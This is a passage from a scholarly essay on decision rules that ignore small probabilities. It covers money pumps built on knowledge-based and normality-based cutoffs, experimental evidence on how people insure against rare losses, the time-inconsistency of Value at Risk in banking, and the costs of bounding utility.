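Kosonen describes a money pump that exploits this cutoff. With illustrative numbers, suppose ticket B pays $1,000 for guessing at least five of seven lottery numbers, and ticket A pays $1 million for guessing all seven. The chance of guessing at least five is 1 in 1,000. Given at least five correct guesses, the chance that all seven are correct is 1 in 100, so A's overall chance of winning is 1 in 100,000. The agent treats a claim as known if it has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of being false. It therefore knows that A will lose, but doesn't know that B will lose.

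The agent holds B. If it learns that it has guessed at least five numbers correctly, a dealer will offer to swap B for A. At that point B is certain to pay $1,000, while A has a 1 in 100 chance of paying $1 million, an expected value of $10,000. The agent will no longer know that A will lose, so it will accept. Before the draw, the dealer offers to cancel the swap for 50 cents.

| | Fewer than five right | Five or six right | All seven right |
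|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before the draw | 99.9% | 0.099% | 0.001% |
| Pay, and keep B | −$0.50 | $999.50 | $999.50 |
| Don't pay, and swap B for A | $0 | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| Don't pay, and keep B | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The agent knows that it won't get all seven right, so it ignores the last column. B is then worth about 99 cents, or 49 cents after the fee. Not paying is worth nothing, because the agent foresees that it would swap B for a ticket it knows will lose. So it pays the 50 cents, and ends up 50 cents worse off in every column than if it had refused and kept B. If it had ignored nothing, it would have valued the right to swap, since not paying is worth $10 on average and paying only 50 cents.

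This pump has the same form as the one against agents who violate Independence. An agent that ignored every state with a probability below 1 in 10,000 would make the same choices, so it doesn't matter here that the agent counts as knowing the ignored outcome won't happen. Kosonen says the trouble arises whenever an agent knows something, could lose that knowledge by getting certain evidence, and doesn't know that it won't get that evidence.

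She also suggests a possible escape based on the KK principle, according to which anyone who knows something also knows that they know it. If the principle is true, she argues, the agent can't know that A will lose while being unsure whether it will keep that knowledge. Either it doesn't know that A will lose, so A is worth something, or it knows that it won't guess even five numbers, so both tickets are worthless. In this example, the 1 in 1,000 chance of guessing five is too high for the agent to know that it won't. The agent therefore doesn't know that A will lose, so it values the swap correctly and refuses to pay.

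The KK principle doesn't quite establish this, though. The agent could know today that it knows A will lose, without knowing that it will still know this after checking its numbers. The escape seems to need the stronger principle that an agent knows something only if it also knows that it won't lose this knowledge after getting more evidence.

That principle would leave the agent with very little knowledge about games of chance. Suppose it watches someone toss a fair coin. The chance of fourteen tails in a row is 1 in 16,384, which seems low enough for the agent to know it won't happen. But after one tail, the chance of thirteen more is 1 in 8,192, which is too high for knowledge. The agent doesn't know that the first toss will be heads, so by the stronger principle it didn't know that there wouldn't be fourteen tails. It can't know that there won't be 27 either, because after fourteen tails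 only thirteen more would be needed, and it would lose that knowledge. The same reasoning works for a run of any length. The agent can therefore no longer ignore any of the prizes in the St Petersburg game, and the game's expected payout is unlimited again.

### Knowledge that lapses when more is at stake

Some philosophers think knowledge also depends on the stakes. Schroeder (2017), in *Rational Stability under Pragmatic Encroachment*, defines pragmatic encroachment as the view that what someone knows, or may rationally believe, can depend directly on practical features of their situation, and not only because those features are evidence. In the usual example, Hannah wants to deposit a cheque on a Friday but sees a long queue and decides to come back on Saturday, because she remembers that the bank was open the Saturday before. If little depends on the cheque, people tend to say she knows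 the bank will be open. They are less inclined to say so if her whole life depends on depositing it before Monday, although her evidence is the same.

Theories differ about what changes. Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath hold that a person is justified in believing something only if it is well enough supported to act on. Jacob Ross and Mark Schroeder think that believing something involves a disposition to treat it as true by default when reasoning, which may be irrational if a mistake would be very bad. Roger Clarke identifies belief with complete certainty, but lets certainty depend on the context. Hannah's credence, or degree of confidence, could then be 1 in one context and lower in another without any change in her evidence. Keefe (2026), in *Belief, certainty and vagueness*, argues that Clarke's position is not viable. More broadly, Kim (2012), in *The Context-Sensitivity of Rationality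 and Knowledge*, argues that rational deliberation requires identifying which possibilities are relevant to a decision, and that rational beliefs and preferences may therefore change with the context.

If an agent ignores whatever it knows or firmly believes won't happen, then on all these theories what it ignores depends on the context. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the bank will be shut on Saturday, and queueing today would be as bad for Hannah as losing $5. If missing the deadline would cost her $100, waiting until Saturday has an expected cost of $1, and she can take it for granted that the bank will be open. If missing the deadline would cost her $10,000, the expected cost is $100, and she can't. In general, she can ignore the chance that the bank will be shut only if that chance is below $5 divided by the loss.

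This is again the cutoff c/U, which excludes outcomes that add little to expected utility. A mugger could therefore destroy his victim's knowledge that he is lying just by promising more. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz also points out that decision theory can explain, without mentioning knowledge, when Hannah should queue. On this version of the view, she doesn't know the bank will be open unless ignoring the risk would make no difference to her choice, so her knowledge doesn't affect the decision.

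A cutoff based on knowledge can still do harm over several decisions. Suppose Hannah is certain on Friday morning that the bank will open the next day. She also knows that at noon she will receive a cheque that she must deposit by Monday or lose her house, and that this will lower her credence to 99%. In the afternoon, a dealer will offer her a ticket for 9 cents that pays $10 if the bank is shut. She will buy it, because by then she will think it is worth 10 cents. In the morning she considers the ticket worthless, so she expects to waste 9 cents. The dealer now offers her 1 cent to promise him $10 if the bank is shut. Assuming $10 is too small a sum to disturb her certainty, she accepts, because she is certain she will never have to pay and the cent offsets a little of the expected waste. The two bets cancel out, so she loses 8 cents whether or not the bank opens, even though she knew about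 both offers from the beginning.

Philosophers dispute whether such losses are a sign of irrationality. Bob Beddor compares people whose evidence shifts with the stakes to forgetful people, who also seem open to guaranteed losses but aren't irrational. Bradley (2024), in *How to lose your memory without losing your money*, rejects the comparison. A forgetful person who knows that two bets add up to a sure loss can work out what their earlier, better-informed self must have thought, and defer to it. Someone who expects to learn something can likewise defer to their later self. But Hannah has the same evidence about the bank in the morning and in the afternoon. Neither her morning self nor her afternoon self thinks the other is better informed, so neither defers.

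Bradley notes that this argument doesn't apply to Fantl and McGrath's theory or to Schroeder's, because on both theories the stakes affect only knowledge and belief, not evidence or credences. Hannah's credence would then be 99% all day, and she would refuse the dealer's cent. But she loses this protection if she also conditionalises on what she knows. In the morning, when she knows that the bank will open, she would bet as if this were certain, and in the afternoon, when she no longer knows it, she would bet as if there were a 1% chance that the bank won't open.

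Weatherson (2024) argues in *Knowledge* that long odds, rather than high stakes as such, threaten knowledge. This would protect Hannah from the dealer. His morning offer asks her to risk $10 for a cent, and at those odds she would no longer know that the bank will open. But she is safe because she stops ignoring a chance as soon as someone offers her a bet where it matters, so she makes the same choice she would have made by following expected utility theory.

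### What would need explaining

Martin Smith, who raised the problem of the two kinds of asbestos, would let an agent ignore an outcome if it would be abnormal given the evidence, meaning that it would need a special explanation. If a bus ride that normally takes 20 minutes takes an hour, there must be a reason, such as a breakdown, but if a poker player with three of a kind loses to a better hand, that is just bad luck. Smith's rule depends on neither the stakes nor a probability cutoff.

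Smith uses this to explain a moral difference. Many people would drive to a pharmacy to get painkillers for a friend's headache without thinking about the tiny risk of killing someone on the way. They would not get the painkillers by entering an innocent person in a lottery in which one ticket means death, even if the lottery had so many tickets that it was safer than the drive. A death on the drive would need an explanation, such as brake failure, but the fatal ticket could be drawn as easily as any other.

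To turn this into a decision rule, Smith gives each possibility X a degree of abnormality, ab(X). The most normal possibilities have degree 0, the next most normal have degree 1, and so on, up to infinity for what is impossible. Explaining why "X or Y" is true takes only an explanation of one of them, so

ab(X or Y) = the lower of ab(X) and ab(Y)

The agent sets a limit t and ignores every state whose degree is above t. It rescales the probabilities of the remaining states and picks the option with the highest expected utility. Probability determines only how much each remaining state counts. Smith leaves open whether an agent may also use ordinary expected utility, and in a later paper he explicitly allows both.

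The formula for "X or Y" implies that an agent can never ignore any ticket in a lottery where every ticket is equally normal. Some ticket has to win, so "ticket 1 or ticket 2 or … wins" has degree 0, and each ticket's winning must have degree 0 too. The formula also means that a householder can't justify ignoring the risk of asbestos by dividing it into blue and brown, because at least one of the two must be as normal as asbestos in general. Smith's *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory* shows that the rule never selects a dominated option if the agent breaks ties using full expected utilities.

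The rule protects the victim of Pascal's mugging, because the mugger's having magic powers would take a lot of explaining. But it doesn't protect against bets on unlikely results of a fair random process, such as coin tosses, so the St Petersburg game is still worth any price if utility has no upper limit.

It can also let an agent ignore outcomes that are quite likely. Smith describes a damaged building whose roof rests on 20 supports and will collapse if any of them fails. Each support has passed careful tests, so its failure would be abnormal. The collapse is no more abnormal than the failure of a single support, so someone thinking of moving in might be allowed to ignore it. But if each support has an independent 2% chance of failing, the chance of a collapse is about 33%. Smith leaves this problem open. He could set a higher limit so that the collapse counts, but he concedes that this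 would seem ad hoc without an independent reason.

Lundgren and Stefánsson object that the rule also lets people ignore extremely severe risks, but Smith thinks it should. One route to the shops might pass some diplomatic buildings and carry a slightly higher chance of a collision with an envoy whose absence from urgent talks leads to nuclear war. He thinks a shopper can ignore this and choose by distance and prices. That is plausible for an ordinary trip, but the rule has the same problem as a fixed probability cutoff when applied to Barrington's example of a car wired to set off the world's nuclear weapons. If hitting a pedestrian is abnormal enough to ignore in an ordinary car, the rule lets the driver of Barrington's car ignore it too.

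### When evidence changes what is normal

An agent that follows Smith's rule would not pay the dealer in Kosonen's lottery. All the results are equally normal, so it ignores none of them and values the right to swap. More generally, a dealer can't make a state ignorable by mixing prospects with coins, dice or lotteries, because the result of a fair draw doesn't make a state more abnormal. The agent ignores the same possibilities before and after the draw, so its preferences satisfy Independence for such mixtures.

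But other evidence can change what is normal. Smith considers someone about to book a trip who wonders whether they are in the early stages of Lyme disease. Without symptoms or a known tick bite, they may ignore the possibility. If they find evidence of a bite, the disease would need less explanation, and they might have to take it into account.

This is enough for a money pump. Under Smith's definitions, degrees of abnormality add up:

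ab(bite and disease) = ab(bite) + ab(disease, given a bite)

Suppose both degrees on the right are 1, and the limit is 1. A traveller going hiking before a holiday counts the possibility of a bite, but ignores the possibility of a bite that causes the disease, because that possibility has degree 2. Once she has found a bite, the disease has degree 1, so she counts it.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that she finds a bite, and a 5% chance that a bite gives her the disease, which she can't get any other way. The holiday is worth $1,000 to her if she stays well, but falling ill abroad would be as bad as losing $100,000. She can cancel for free. If she finds a bite, going is worth 0.95 × $1,000 − 0.05 × $100,000 = −$4,050, so she will cancel.

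Before the hike, a dealer offers to remove her right to cancel the holiday, charging $10. She ignores the 0.5% chance of being bitten and falling ill, so she values the holiday without that right at $1,000, or $990 after paying. If she keeps the right, she expects to cancel after a bite, so she values keeping it at only (0.90 ÷ 0.995) × $1,000, or about $905, and she pays the dealer. Whatever happens, she ends up $10 worse off than if she had refused the offer and gone on the holiday whether or not she was bitten. If she ignored nothing, she would value keeping the right at $900 and giving it up for $10 at only $485.

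Smith could reply that the traveller may use ordinary expected utility instead and turn the dealer down. But his theory also counts paying as rational, and if she can switch between the two methods, she can lose money without any new evidence. Suppose she can't cancel and is offered full insurance against the $100,000 loss. The insurance is worth $500 to her under ordinary expected utility and nothing if she ignores the disease. She might buy it for $400 on Monday using expected utility, then sell it for $1 on Tuesday because she now ignores the disease.

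She could keep to her original plan by lowering her limit from 1 to 0 when she finds a bite, so that the disease is still too abnormal to count. An agent with a probability cutoff could similarly raise the cutoff in line with the probabilities. She would refuse the dealer and save her $10, but if she found a bite, she would go on the holiday despite a 5% chance of an illness as bad as losing $100,000.

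## Do people and financial institutions that ignore rare events reverse their choices?

The agents in all these examples follow their rules exactly, which real people seldom do. But economists and psychologists have watched people decide whether to insure against unlikely losses, and many financial firms use risk measures with a built-in cutoff. Three claims need separate evidence: that people or firms neglect rare events, that they change their choices as a result, and that someone exploits this to take money from them.

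### Insuring against a 1% chance

McClelland, Schulze and Coursey (1993), in *Insurance for Low-Probability Hazards*, asked people to bid real money for insurance against a loss of $4, at probabilities from 1% to 90%. The average bid was close to the expected loss except at 1%. At 1%, the expected loss is 4 cents, but some people bid nothing and others bid much more.

McClelland and colleagues found a similar split in a second experiment, where a 1% chance of losing $40 made insurance worth 40 cents on average. This suggests that the first split didn't arise only because 4 cents was too little to bother about. The second split lasted through 50 rounds. If each round carried its own 1% chance of a loss, someone who never insured would lose $20 on average over the series, but would have about a 60% chance of losing nothing. Many people would therefore learn little about a 1% risk even from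 50 rounds.

A cutoff above 1% explains the bids of zero but not the high ones. The usual rival explanation is that people weight probabilities gradually and give small ones too much weight. Someone who treats a 1% chance as if it were 5% would bid up to $2 for the $40 insurance. Cubitt, Kopsacheilis and Starmer (2020) found that people generally overweight rare events, even when they learn about them by sampling. But someone who overweights a 1% chance would never bid zero. The simplest reading is that some people ignore a risk that others exaggerate. An average can hide this difference. If half the bidders offered nothing and half offered 80 cents, the average would be 40 cents, although nobody bid that.

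A bid of zero doesn't prove that the bidder has a cutoff, either. *Preference for Insuring against Probable Small Losses* (1977) reports laboratory studies in which people bought more insurance against fairly likely small losses than against unlikely large ones. They may have ignored losses below some probability. Or each extra dollar lost may have hurt them less than the one before, so that losing $40 was less than 100 times as bad as losing 40 cents. Someone who feels this way would rather gamble than pay a fair premium, but a cutoff explains the zeros better, because that person would still pay something. They would also bid too little when the loss was more likely, which is not what the average bids in the 1993 experiment suggest.

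Kunreuther and Pauly (2004) argue in *Neglecting Disaster* that the threshold comes from the effort of finding out how likely a rare event is, which makes it much like the cutoff that saves an agent effort. Their account may well fit people who never look at flood maps, but it can't explain why people bid nothing when an experimenter has told them the probability.

Some people ignore unlikely losses even when the sums are large. *Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters* describes an experiment in which many people would pay nothing to insure against very unlikely losses, whether the researchers gave them exact or ambiguous probabilities. Many others would pay surprisingly large amounts. Fewer people offered nothing when the probabilities were ambiguous, so they seem to have been more willing to ignore a danger when they knew exactly how unlikely it was. This makes it harder to claim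 that ordinary behaviour supports the epistemic defence of rounding down, which recommends ignoring a small chance when the evidence about it is poor.

The evidence so far shows that people neglect rare events, but not that they change their choices. Testing for a change would require showing people the same danger in two ways. For example, a householder who ignores chances below 5% would ignore a 1% chance of a flood each year, but would take into account the 26% chance of at least one flood in 30 years. Chaudhry, Hand and Kunreuther (2020) suggest in *Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events* that showing people the cumulative figure could lead more of them to buy flood insurance, but they leave open whether the effect lasts.

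The evidence that descriptions matter is more direct. Johnson, Hershey and colleagues (1993), in *Framing, Probability Distortions, and Insurance Decisions*, found that the framing of a risk led consumers to make hypothetical insurance choices that broke basic laws of probability. Paying more for cover against floods than for cover against floods and fires, for example, would break such a law. These consumers resemble the householder with two kinds of asbestos, whose choice depended on how finely he described the danger. But the cause may be different, because a vivid description can make a risk more frightening even to someone who has no cutoff.

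### The same gamble in stages

The best-known experiments on changed choices start from a pattern called the common ratio effect. Suppose someone prefers a sure $50 to an 80% chance of $70, but prefers a 20% chance of $70 to a 25% chance of $50. Dividing every probability in the first pair by four gives the second, so these preferences violate Independence, but the person hasn't yet abandoned a plan.

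To see whether they would, an experimenter can put a lottery in front of the choice. The lottery has a 75% chance of sending the person home with nothing. That gives four versions of the problem:

| Version | What the person chooses between |
|---|---|
| No lottery | A sure $50, or an 80% chance of $70 |
| Choice after the lottery | The same, once the person has survived the lottery |
| Choice before the lottery | The same, but the person must commit to one beforehand |
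| One draw | A 25% chance of $50, or a 20% chance of $70 |

An expected utility maximiser makes the same choice in all four rows, but someone who shows the common ratio effect must switch somewhere between the top and bottom rows. Each possible switch violates a different principle.

Separability rules out a switch between the first two rows. Cubitt, Ruiz-Martos and Starmer (2005), in *Are bygones bygones?*, define it as the principle that behaviour doesn't depend on history or on what can no longer happen. They note that the psychology of emotion gives some reason to doubt it. A person who has just survived a lottery might feel lucky, for example. Timing independence rules out a switch between the middle two rows, since it requires the same choice before the lottery as after it. Under the last principle, reduction of compound lotteries, people should treat two draws in a row as one draw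 with the same overall chances.

Only a violation of timing independence is dynamic inconsistency, because only then does the person commit to one option beforehand and want another when the time comes. Cubitt, Starmer and Sugden (1998), in *Dynamic Choice and the Common Ratio Effect*, tested four principles of dynamic choice with real payments and found that people violate timing independence. They designed the experiment so that it did not assume any of the principles. The common method of asking each person several questions and paying out on one picked at random puts every choice inside a lottery, and so assumes that a preceding lottery makes no difference.

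In a later experiment, reported in *When Allais meets Ulysses*, each person faced several versions of the problem, and the size of the probabilities played an important role in whether people violated the reduction principle. Some apparent changes of mind may therefore come from the way people combine two stages rather than from a wish to abandon a plan. Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann (2025), in *How common is the common-ratio effect?*, re-examined 14,909 observations from 39 articles and found that the effect depends systematically on how researchers design and run the experiment. The share of people who switch in one laboratory may therefore differ from the share who would switch elsewhere.

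Staged choices of this kind also tell us little about cutoffs, because hardly anyone would ignore a 20% chance of $70. Gradual weighting explains the switch better, if 20% and 25% feel nearly the same but 80% and certainty don't. The 1998 result does support the weaker claim that people who violate Independence sometimes become dynamically inconsistent too. Kosonen's money pump relies on such a change of preference, but the change alone doesn't lose anyone money. A person who switches between the middle two rows ends up with a different gamble, and a dealer could profit only by charging for the switch. The experiment tested principles of choice and didn't test whether people would pay.

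### A cutoff for banks

Financial firms have written a cutoff into their rules. Value at Risk, or VaR, is a loss that a firm will exceed with no more than a set probability over a set period. If L is the loss and α the probability,

VaR(L) = the smallest m for which P(L > m) ≤ α

If a portfolio has a one-day value at risk (VaR) of $1 million at 5%, there is at most a 5% chance that it will lose more than $1 million in a day. To calculate VaR, an analyst in effect trims the worst 5% of outcomes, as some of the agents in earlier examples do, and reports the worst remaining outcome.

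Basak and Shapiro (2001), in *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management*, describe how VaR became the industry standard in the 1990s. From 1997, American regulators required banks and other large firms to quantify their exposure to the markets, and accepted VaR as one way to do it. From January 1998, large banks could also use VaR to calculate how much capital to hold in reserve. The European Union's Solvency II rules for insurers also use a one-year VaR, with α at 0.5%. Part of VaR's appeal is that it lets managers concentrate on "normal market conditions".

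People who rely on value at risk (VaR) do not learn from it how large losses could be in abnormal conditions. A position with a 4% chance of losing $100 and otherwise no loss has a 5% VaR of zero, and the VaR would still be zero if the possible loss were $100 million. If news raises the chance of loss to 8%, the VaR jumps from zero to the full possible loss.

The jump can also happen when a firm combines positions. In an example from *Risk measures and Margining control* (2016), two bonds each have a 4% chance of defaulting and costing the holder 100. Each has a VaR of zero at 5%, but the two together have a VaR of 100. (If the defaults are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.96² = 7.84%, which is above the 5% cutoff.) A bank that checks each trading desk separately could therefore approve both bonds, ignoring a loss it would count if it checked the whole firm. Local officials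 made the same mistake when each ignored the chemical in food.

### Planning with Value at Risk

A bank can approve a position today and reject it after bad news without reversing its choice. Today's probability of a loss is an average of the probabilities that could follow the news. Suppose the chance of the $100 loss is 4% today, and a coin toss decides whether the news is good or bad. If bad news would raise the chance to 8%, good news must lower it to zero. The bank can plan for this by holding the position and selling it if the news is bad.

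More generally, a position that passes today can't be certain to fail tomorrow, and one that fails today can't be certain to pass tomorrow. *A survey of time consistency of dynamic risk measures and dynamic performance measures in discrete time* (2016) confirms that VaR has this weak kind of consistency.

The problem arises when a bank uses VaR to compare two plans. Suppose the bank holds this position and can insure it for $10 after bad news. It wants to minimize its VaR, still at the 5% level.

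| | Never insure | Insure after bad news |
|---|---|---|
| VaR today | $0 | $10 |
| VaR after bad news | $100 | $10 |
| VaR after good news | $0 | $0 |

Today the bank sees a 4% chance of losing $100, which is too small to count in the measure, and a 50% chance of spending $10, which is large enough to count, so it plans not to insure. If the news is bad, it wants the insurance after all, even though its plan already allowed for bad news. Cheridito and Stadje (2009) show in *Time-inconsistency of VaR and time-consistent alternatives* that VaR is not time-consistent and can lead to this sort of dynamically inconsistent behaviour.

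If the bank cared only about its VaR, a dealer could exploit it as in the pump with the $1 ticket, by charging it $5 to cancel its right to insure. The bank would pay because this would lower its VaR today from $10 to $5. But real banks mostly look for profit and treat VaR as a limit. With a limit of $20, for example, both plans would pass today, and the bank would have no reason to pay the dealer.

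Cheridito and Stadje's first repair is to apply VaR one period at a time, starting from the end. *Time-consistency of risk measures with GARCH volatilities and their estimation* (2015) sets out the rule. Write V for the new measure, t for the date and T for the final date:

V at T = L

V at t = the VaR, over one period, of V at t + 1

In the example, an uninsured bank has a VaR of $100 after bad news and zero after good news. The rule treats these figures as losses. Today there is a 50% chance of the $100 figure, so today's measure is $100. If the bank plans to insure, the same calculation gives $10. The bank therefore plans to insure, and still wants to when the bad news arrives.

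Ordinary VaR is inconsistent over time even in a GARCH model, where each day's volatility depends on what happened the day before. Using a model that already builds the future one step at a time therefore doesn't remove the need for this extra machinery. *Tight Approximations of Dynamic Risk Measures* (2011) gives a theorem that any time-consistent measure can be written as a chain of one-period measures, so any repair must be equivalent to such a chain.

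Chaining one-period VaRs also has drawbacks, as two loans of $100 show. The first has a 4% chance of default in each of the next ten years, so the chance that it defaults within ten years is 1 − 0.96¹⁰, or about 34%. Ordinary ten-year VaR at 5% counts the whole $100, but the chained measure is zero because the chance of default in each year is below 5%. The second loan defaults only if two unlikely events happen, one this year and one next year, each with a probability of 6%. Ordinary VaR ignores the overall chance of 0.36%, but the chained measure is the full $100 because the probability at each step is above 5%. A bank that used the chained measure would therefore ignore a 34% chance of losing $100 but count a 0.36% chance of the same loss. It would keep to its plans, but it would make the same mistake as the commuter who judges each railway crossing separately.

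Cheridito and Stadje's other repair uses average VaR, which is the average loss in the worst 5% of cases. If a trader has a 4% chance of losing $100 and otherwise loses nothing, the worst 5% is made up of that 4% and another 1% with no loss, so the average is $80. This figure grows with the loss, so the trader can't hide a large loss by making it unlikely. The resulting measure is also "coherent", which means, among other things, that the figure for two positions combined is never more than the sum of their separate figures.

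This measure is consistent because of the chaining, though, not the average. Switzerland's solvency test for insurers uses a tail average, which counts the size of every rare loss. If a firm simply recalculates such an average as news arrives, it can still reject a position today that it is sure to accept tomorrow, a problem that VaR avoids. Suppose a coin toss decides between a certain loss of $40 and a 2% chance of losing $100. After the toss, the average loss over the worst 5% of outcomes is $40 either way. Before the toss, the worst 5% consists of 1% at $100 and 4% at $40, an average of $52. A firm with a limit of $40 would therefore reject the position before the toss and accept it afterwards. The 2016 survey reports that measures of this type fail the weak test that VaR passes.

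### Losses just past the cutoff

A limit on VaR also gives traders a reason to move losses into the rare outcomes that VaR ignores. A binary option pays its buyer a fixed sum only if a given event happens. Suppose a trader must keep the desk's 5% VaR below zero, and sells a binary option for $45,000 that will cost the desk $1 million if an event with a 4% chance occurs. The average profit is $5,000, but the desk keeps the full $45,000 96% of the time, so the sale makes the desk safer as measured by VaR.

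If the trader sells ten such options on the same event, the possible loss rises to nearly $10 million and the VaR improves further. Selling ten options on ten independent events would earn the same premiums much more prudently. But the chance of at least one payout would be 34%, which would break the desk's limit, so the rule gives the trader an incentive to concentrate the losses on one event.

Basak and Shapiro show that even an honest investor can end up in this position. Their investor maximises the expected utility of wealth at some future date, but must keep the chance of finishing below a certain floor to α or less. Under the best plan, the investor behaves in good conditions much like one who doesn't face this limit. In middling conditions, they hold enough insurance to finish exactly at the floor. In the worst conditions, which occur with probability exactly α, they have no protection.

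An investor who may leave some cases uninsured saves the most by leaving out the worst crashes, because protection against those is the most expensive. Which cases they leave uninsured doesn't depend on their wealth or attitude to risk. Basak and Shapiro show that this plan amounts to insuring everything and then selling binary options that pay out in the worst conditions, much as the trader did.

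This investor loses more in a severe crash than one who has no limit, because they have spent money on insuring the middling cases. The difference is modest in Basak and Shapiro's calculations, where losses in the worst conditions were 1% to 10% larger than without a limit. They also report that losses may be two to ten times larger than under a different rule, which limits the expected size of losses instead of their probability. An investor under that rule buys partial insurance against the worst cases and finishes richer in them than someone with no limit. The main objection to VaR limits is therefore that a better rule was available, and a lesser one is that they make things worse than having no rule.

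The investor never departs from the original plan, though the trades it prescribes look erratic. When the market has fallen and it is unclear whether wealth will finish above the floor, they buy more shares than an investor without a limit would, hoping to get back above it. If the market falls much further, they stop trying to reach the floor and invest as if there were no limit. The model also implies that many such investors together would make prices swing more in falling markets and less in rising ones. Basak and Shapiro suggest that this may help explain the heavy losses of some banks and hedge funds in August 1998, but their model shows only that VaR limits could have had this effect.

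The limit in this model applies once, to the chance of finishing below the floor as calculated on the first day. *Optimal Dynamic Trading Strategies with Risk Limits* objects that the models behind such criticisms are either static or dynamically inconsistent. It describes a dynamically consistent model of trading under VaR limits in which the concerns about extra risk and extreme losses don't apply. Checking again might help because, if bad news raises the chance of a payout on the trader's options from 4% to 8%, a limit that the bank recalculates every day forces the trader to buy them back before the loss arrives. However, Basak and Shapiro report that the investor's plan kept the same structure when they studied a limit that applies repeatedly. Whether repeated checks help probably depends on how often the bank recalculates and how far ahead it looks, since a daily check gives no protection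 against a loss that comes without warning.

Traders can exploit VaR, but not by charging a bank for reversing its own choices, as a money pump would. Boyle, Hardy and Vorst explain in *Life after VaR* how to game the measure with options, and mention someone who manipulated a bank's VaR system. The trader who sells binary options profits because the bank neglects rare losses, and would profit just as much if the bank's preferences never changed. Making VaR time-consistent wouldn't stop him, because in a single period the chained measure ignores a 4% chance too. Someone who feeds false figures into a system deceives the bank about its risks, which could defeat any measure of risk, with or without a cutoff.

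## Can any rule neglect remote chances and stay consistent over time?

The trader who sells binary options can exploit a bank because the bank's risk measure ignores losses that are unlikely enough. An agent can turn down most long shots without treating any probability as zero if it maximises expected utility and its utilities have an upper limit. Even the largest prize may then be worth too little to make up for a small chance of winning it.

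### A limit on utility

If the status quo has utility 0 and utility always stays below a limit of 1, then a gamble that gives a prize with probability p, and otherwise the status quo, has an expected utility below p. A sure good worth 0.01 therefore beats every gamble with less than a 1% chance of anything better than the status quo. If the sure good is worth 0.0001, that threshold falls to 0.01%.

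The level acts like a cutoff that depends on the stakes, but it depends on what the agent would give up, not on the size of the prize. The value of a chance also doesn't jump at this level. If a prize is worth 0.95, a 1.1% chance of it is worth 0.01045, slightly more than the sure 0.01, and a 0.9% chance is worth 0.00855, slightly less. The agent still counts the 0.9% chance and would choose it over a sure good worth 0.008.

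This agent also resists the dealer with the $1 ticket. Suppose losing the $1 million has a utility of −0.5, and ignore the tiny utility of winning $1. Once the gamble E has come up, playing it carries a 40% chance of the loss, so it is worth 0.4 × (−0.5) = −0.2, while swapping it for nothing is worth 0. At the start, the agent multiplies both values by E's 2% chance of coming up and gets −0.004 and 0. Multiplying both by the same positive number can't change which is larger, so Independence holds. The agent values its right to swap at about 0.004, so it won't pay a cent to give it up.

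The limit only partly defeats Pascal's mugger. If the money he wants is worth one billionth of the distance to the limit, a victim who thinks there is a one in a quadrillion chance that he is honest will refuse whatever he promises. But Kosonen points out that there is always some smaller sum the victim would pay, and that a mugger who keeps coming back might still collect a lot. Someone also has to decide where the limit lies. If it is very high compared with the value of everyday goods, the agent will still chase very unlikely prizes.

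### What the limit costs

An agent with such a limit is timid about large goods. In an example Kosonen takes from Beckstead and Thomas, one prospect creates many happy lives if a fair coin lands heads and gives one person a headache if it lands tails. The other creates vastly more happy lives on heads and gives two people headaches on tails. If the smaller number of lives already brings utility close enough to the limit, the extra lives add less utility than the extra headache takes away, so the agent prefers the first prospect. Similarly, an agent with a lower limit on utility might accept a chance of vastly more miserable lives in return for an equal chance of one more lollipop.

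An agent with bounded utility can even prefer a small chance of a modest good to a large chance of a great one. Suppose the world's value is capped at 1. There is a 90% chance that humanity's past was so good that the value is already 0.999, and a 10% chance that the past was mediocre and the value is 0.5. One option creates many happy lives if the past was great, which can add at most 0.001. Another creates a few happy lives if the past was mediocre, which adds 0.01. The first is worth at most 0.9 × 0.001 = 0.0009 and the second is worth 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, so the agent chooses the second.

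Kosonen's own result concerns people who think that an outcome is better when it contains more total well-being. To combine this view with a limit on utility, they have to convert the total, w, into a utility that levels off, such as w ÷ (w + 1). Suppose Alice is the only person affected. Safe gives her a well-being of 1, and Risky gives her 2.1 or 0 with equal probability. If a gamble's value to Alice is her expected well-being, Risky is better for her, at 1.05. But the utility of Safe is 0.5, and the expected utility of Risky is ½ × (2.1 ÷ 3.1), or about 0.34. The theory therefore recommends Safe, even though Risky is better for Alice and nobody else is affected.

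Kosonen shows that the problem returns when other people exist, even if Alice is equally cautious about her own well-being and uses the same formula for it. Suppose Risky now gives Alice 4 or 0.5. By her formula, Risky is worth about 0.57 and Safe is worth 0.5, so Risky is better for her. Suppose also that, whatever she chooses, other people have a total well-being of 96 in the state where Risky would give her 4, and none in the other state. Choosing Risky over Safe then raises the world's utility by only about 0.0003 in the first state, from 97/98 to 100/101, and still lowers it by 0.17 in the second. The theory again picks Safe, although Risky is better for Alice and makes no difference to anyone else.

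This is a serious objection to a limit, but it is not a reason to prefer a cutoff. A cutoff violates the same principle, as the example of gunfire above a crowd showed.

Russell and Isaacs (2020), in *Infinite Prospects*, doubt the usual arguments for a limit. They argue that people's intuitions about huge numbers are unreliable, and cite an experiment in which one group would pay no more to save 20,000 birds than another would to save 2,000. The feeling that additional lives eventually stop mattering could be the same mistake.

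### Uncertainty about the rest of the world

Tarsney (2018), in *Exceeding Expectations*, tries to do without both a limit and a cutoff. On his theory, an agent may choose any option that no other option stochastically dominates. One option stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching each level of value, and a higher chance of reaching some level. For example, a ticket that pays $2 if a fair coin lands tails stochastically dominates one that pays $1 if it lands heads. The first ticket isn't better in every state, since it pays nothing on heads, but it offers the same chance of a larger prize.

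By itself, this rule is too weak to require an agent to prefer a 50% chance of saving 1,000 lives to a 51% chance of saving ten. But Tarsney points out that people who care about the total value in the world are uncertain how much value the world contains independently of their choice. Adding this background uncertainty to each option can make one option dominate another that it didn't dominate before.

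Suppose an agent can either save one life for certain or take a long shot that has probability p of saving a vast number. For any target for the world's total value, measured in lives, saving the one life makes the difference only if the rest of the world falls short by one life or less. If the prize is big enough, the long shot makes up any shortfall with probability p. So the long shot gives the better chance of reaching the target if p is greater than the probability that a shortfall is one life or less, given that there is one. If this is true for every target, the long shot stochastically dominates saving the one life.

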